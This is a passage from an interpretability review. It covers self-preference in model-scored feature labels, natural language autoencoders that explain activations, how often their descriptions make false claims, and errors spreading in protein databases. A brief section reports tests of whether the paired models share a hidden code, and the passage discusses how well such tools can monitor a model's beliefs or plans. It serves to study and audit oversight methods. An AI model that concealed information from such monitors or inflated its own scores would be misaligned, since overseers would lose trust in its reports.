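| GPT-2 | +0.257 | +0.049 | +0.222 | −0.010 |
| Pythia-1.4B | +0.181 | +0.074 | +0.146 | +0.077 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.200 | +0.113 | +0.120 | −0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.093 | −0.097 | −0.181 | −0.198 |

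With random negatives, the two pairings give the same result for all eight models on whether the new SAE's labels score better, but the size of the gain differs. For GPT-2, it is five times as large when Qwen writes the labels as when Mistral does. With close negatives, which activate a similar feature, the gains for GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B disappear when Mistral writes the labels. A researcher who ran only the pairing in which Qwen writes would have been much too confident about those two models.

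Swapping prevents either model from raising a score by recognising its own phrasing or meanings that only it gives to words, but it can't remove mistakes that both models make. Their training texts probably overlap, so they may notice and miss the same patterns. Given passages about Paris, Lyon and Nice, for example, both might choose the label "French cities" and overlook that every passage is a football report.

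The swap also changes the writer and the judge together, so it can't show which of them caused the difference for GPT-2. Letting each model score its own labels as well would make it possible to estimate self-preference:

$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}(s_{QQ}+s_{MM}) - \tfrac{1}{2}(s_{QM}+s_{MQ})$$

The first letter of each subscript stands for the writer and the second for the scorer. If Qwen writes better labels, $s_{QQ}$ and $s_{QM}$ rise equally, and the effect cancels out of $B$. With invented scores of 0.80 and 0.76 for self-scoring and 0.74 and 0.72 for the swapped pairs, $B$ is 0.05.

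### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, has no answer key at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One, the verbalizer, receives the activation for a single token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared error

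$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}(z) \rVert^2$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, $z$ is the description and $\hat{\mathbf{h}}(z)$ is the reconstruction. The resulting NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations of three Claude models. An SAE label covers one feature, whereas an NLA description tries to cover everything in the activation.

Nobody knows exactly what an activation encodes, so researchers can't check a description of one directly. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* defines a good explanation as one from which the activation can be accurately reconstructed. Two copies of the model are trained together, one to write explanations and the other to score them by reconstructing the activation. Both first train on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a model might be "thinking about" as it reads a passage. Without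 that step, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved, so good reconstruction doesn't require readable descriptions.

Besides measuring reconstruction, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests in which they could anticipate what an activation should contain. The descriptions became more informative during training on all three models, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they are more useful for comparing stages of training than for showing that NLAs reveal something new.

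The researchers also checked whether the two models were using a hidden code. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Two case studies checked the descriptions against other evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. It stopped using "rabbit" and ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In the other case, an early version of the model answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a Russian speaker. The team later found training examples with prompts translated into English and answers left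 in the original language. This is good evidence for the general theme of those descriptions, but not for each sentence in them.

Individual sentences in the descriptions are often false. For example, a description of a passage about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the passage never mentions. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the differences were too noisy to use the reconstructor to check single claims. The researchers could test only claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Claims about what a model believes or plans matter most for safety but are harder to check.

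In the original study, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the training method on three open models and found that false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Neither result suggests that better reconstruction will eliminate false claims.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, and that a false description can do that. In the extreme, the verbalizer could write "Paris" for every activation about Rome, and the reconstructor could learn to reconstruct those activations from "Paris". The early training on summaries makes such a complete swap unlikely, but a milder version is plausible. For example,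 naming the wrong king may be an efficient way to convey the right dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that deleting false claims related to the text hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims, which would fit this milder version.

Chalnev independently developed a similar method, and its descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% by guessing. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) quotes Chalnev's interpretation that this mostly confirms the cycle works, "not that the descriptions are good". Simple classifiers also sorted the same activations better than the descriptions did.

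A true statement can also earn no reward. The reconstructor's best guess is the average of all activations that fit the description, so a true detail that changes how widely those activations vary but not their average can't reduce the error. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a more direct test that judges each claim separately. It uses stories and marketplaces built from templates, so the researchers know what each activation should contain. The test is limited to these simple, invented texts.

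### Using an NLA on SAE features

In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026), Lin and Chanin described giving SAE feature directions to the verbalizer on Neuronpedia. Some of the labels were reasonable and matched the features' top passages. They called the experiment "super unscientific" and wrote that they had no idea why it sometimes worked. One reason for caution is that the verbalizer learned to describe whole activations, and a feature's direction is only one part of an activation.

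They also tried using the NLA to score existing labels. One method used the reconstructor to turn a label into an activation, then compared that activation with the feature's direction. The scores were almost always very bad. Comparing the label's wording with the verbalizer's description worked somewhat better. The verbalizer doesn't read the feature's top passages, so agreement between the two texts is some evidence for a label, but both are machine-written and either could be wrong.

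### A precedent from protein databases

Biologists have measured errors in protein function labels, a much older kind of machine-made label. Software often gives a new protein the same label as one with a similar sequence, so a mistake can spread from entry to entry. Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured incorrect function labels in four databases. According to *Key challenges for the creation and maintenance of specialist protein resources*, average error rates in some major databases ranged from 5% to 63% across six enzyme superfamilies, usually because a label was more specific than its evidence supported. A later study, *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations*, reported laboratory tests of 122 sequences, which suggested that at least 78% of one enzyme class might be mislabelled.

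The Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for what genes and proteins do, attaches an evidence code to each annotation. IDA means a direct laboratory assay, ISS means similarity to another sequence, and IEA means an automatic assignment. Biologists can therefore leave out automatic labels when they build or test a new method.

No one seems to have made a comparable measurement of how errors spread for feature labels. Researchers could do so by putting known mistakes into part of a training set and counting how often they reappear in the labels of other features.
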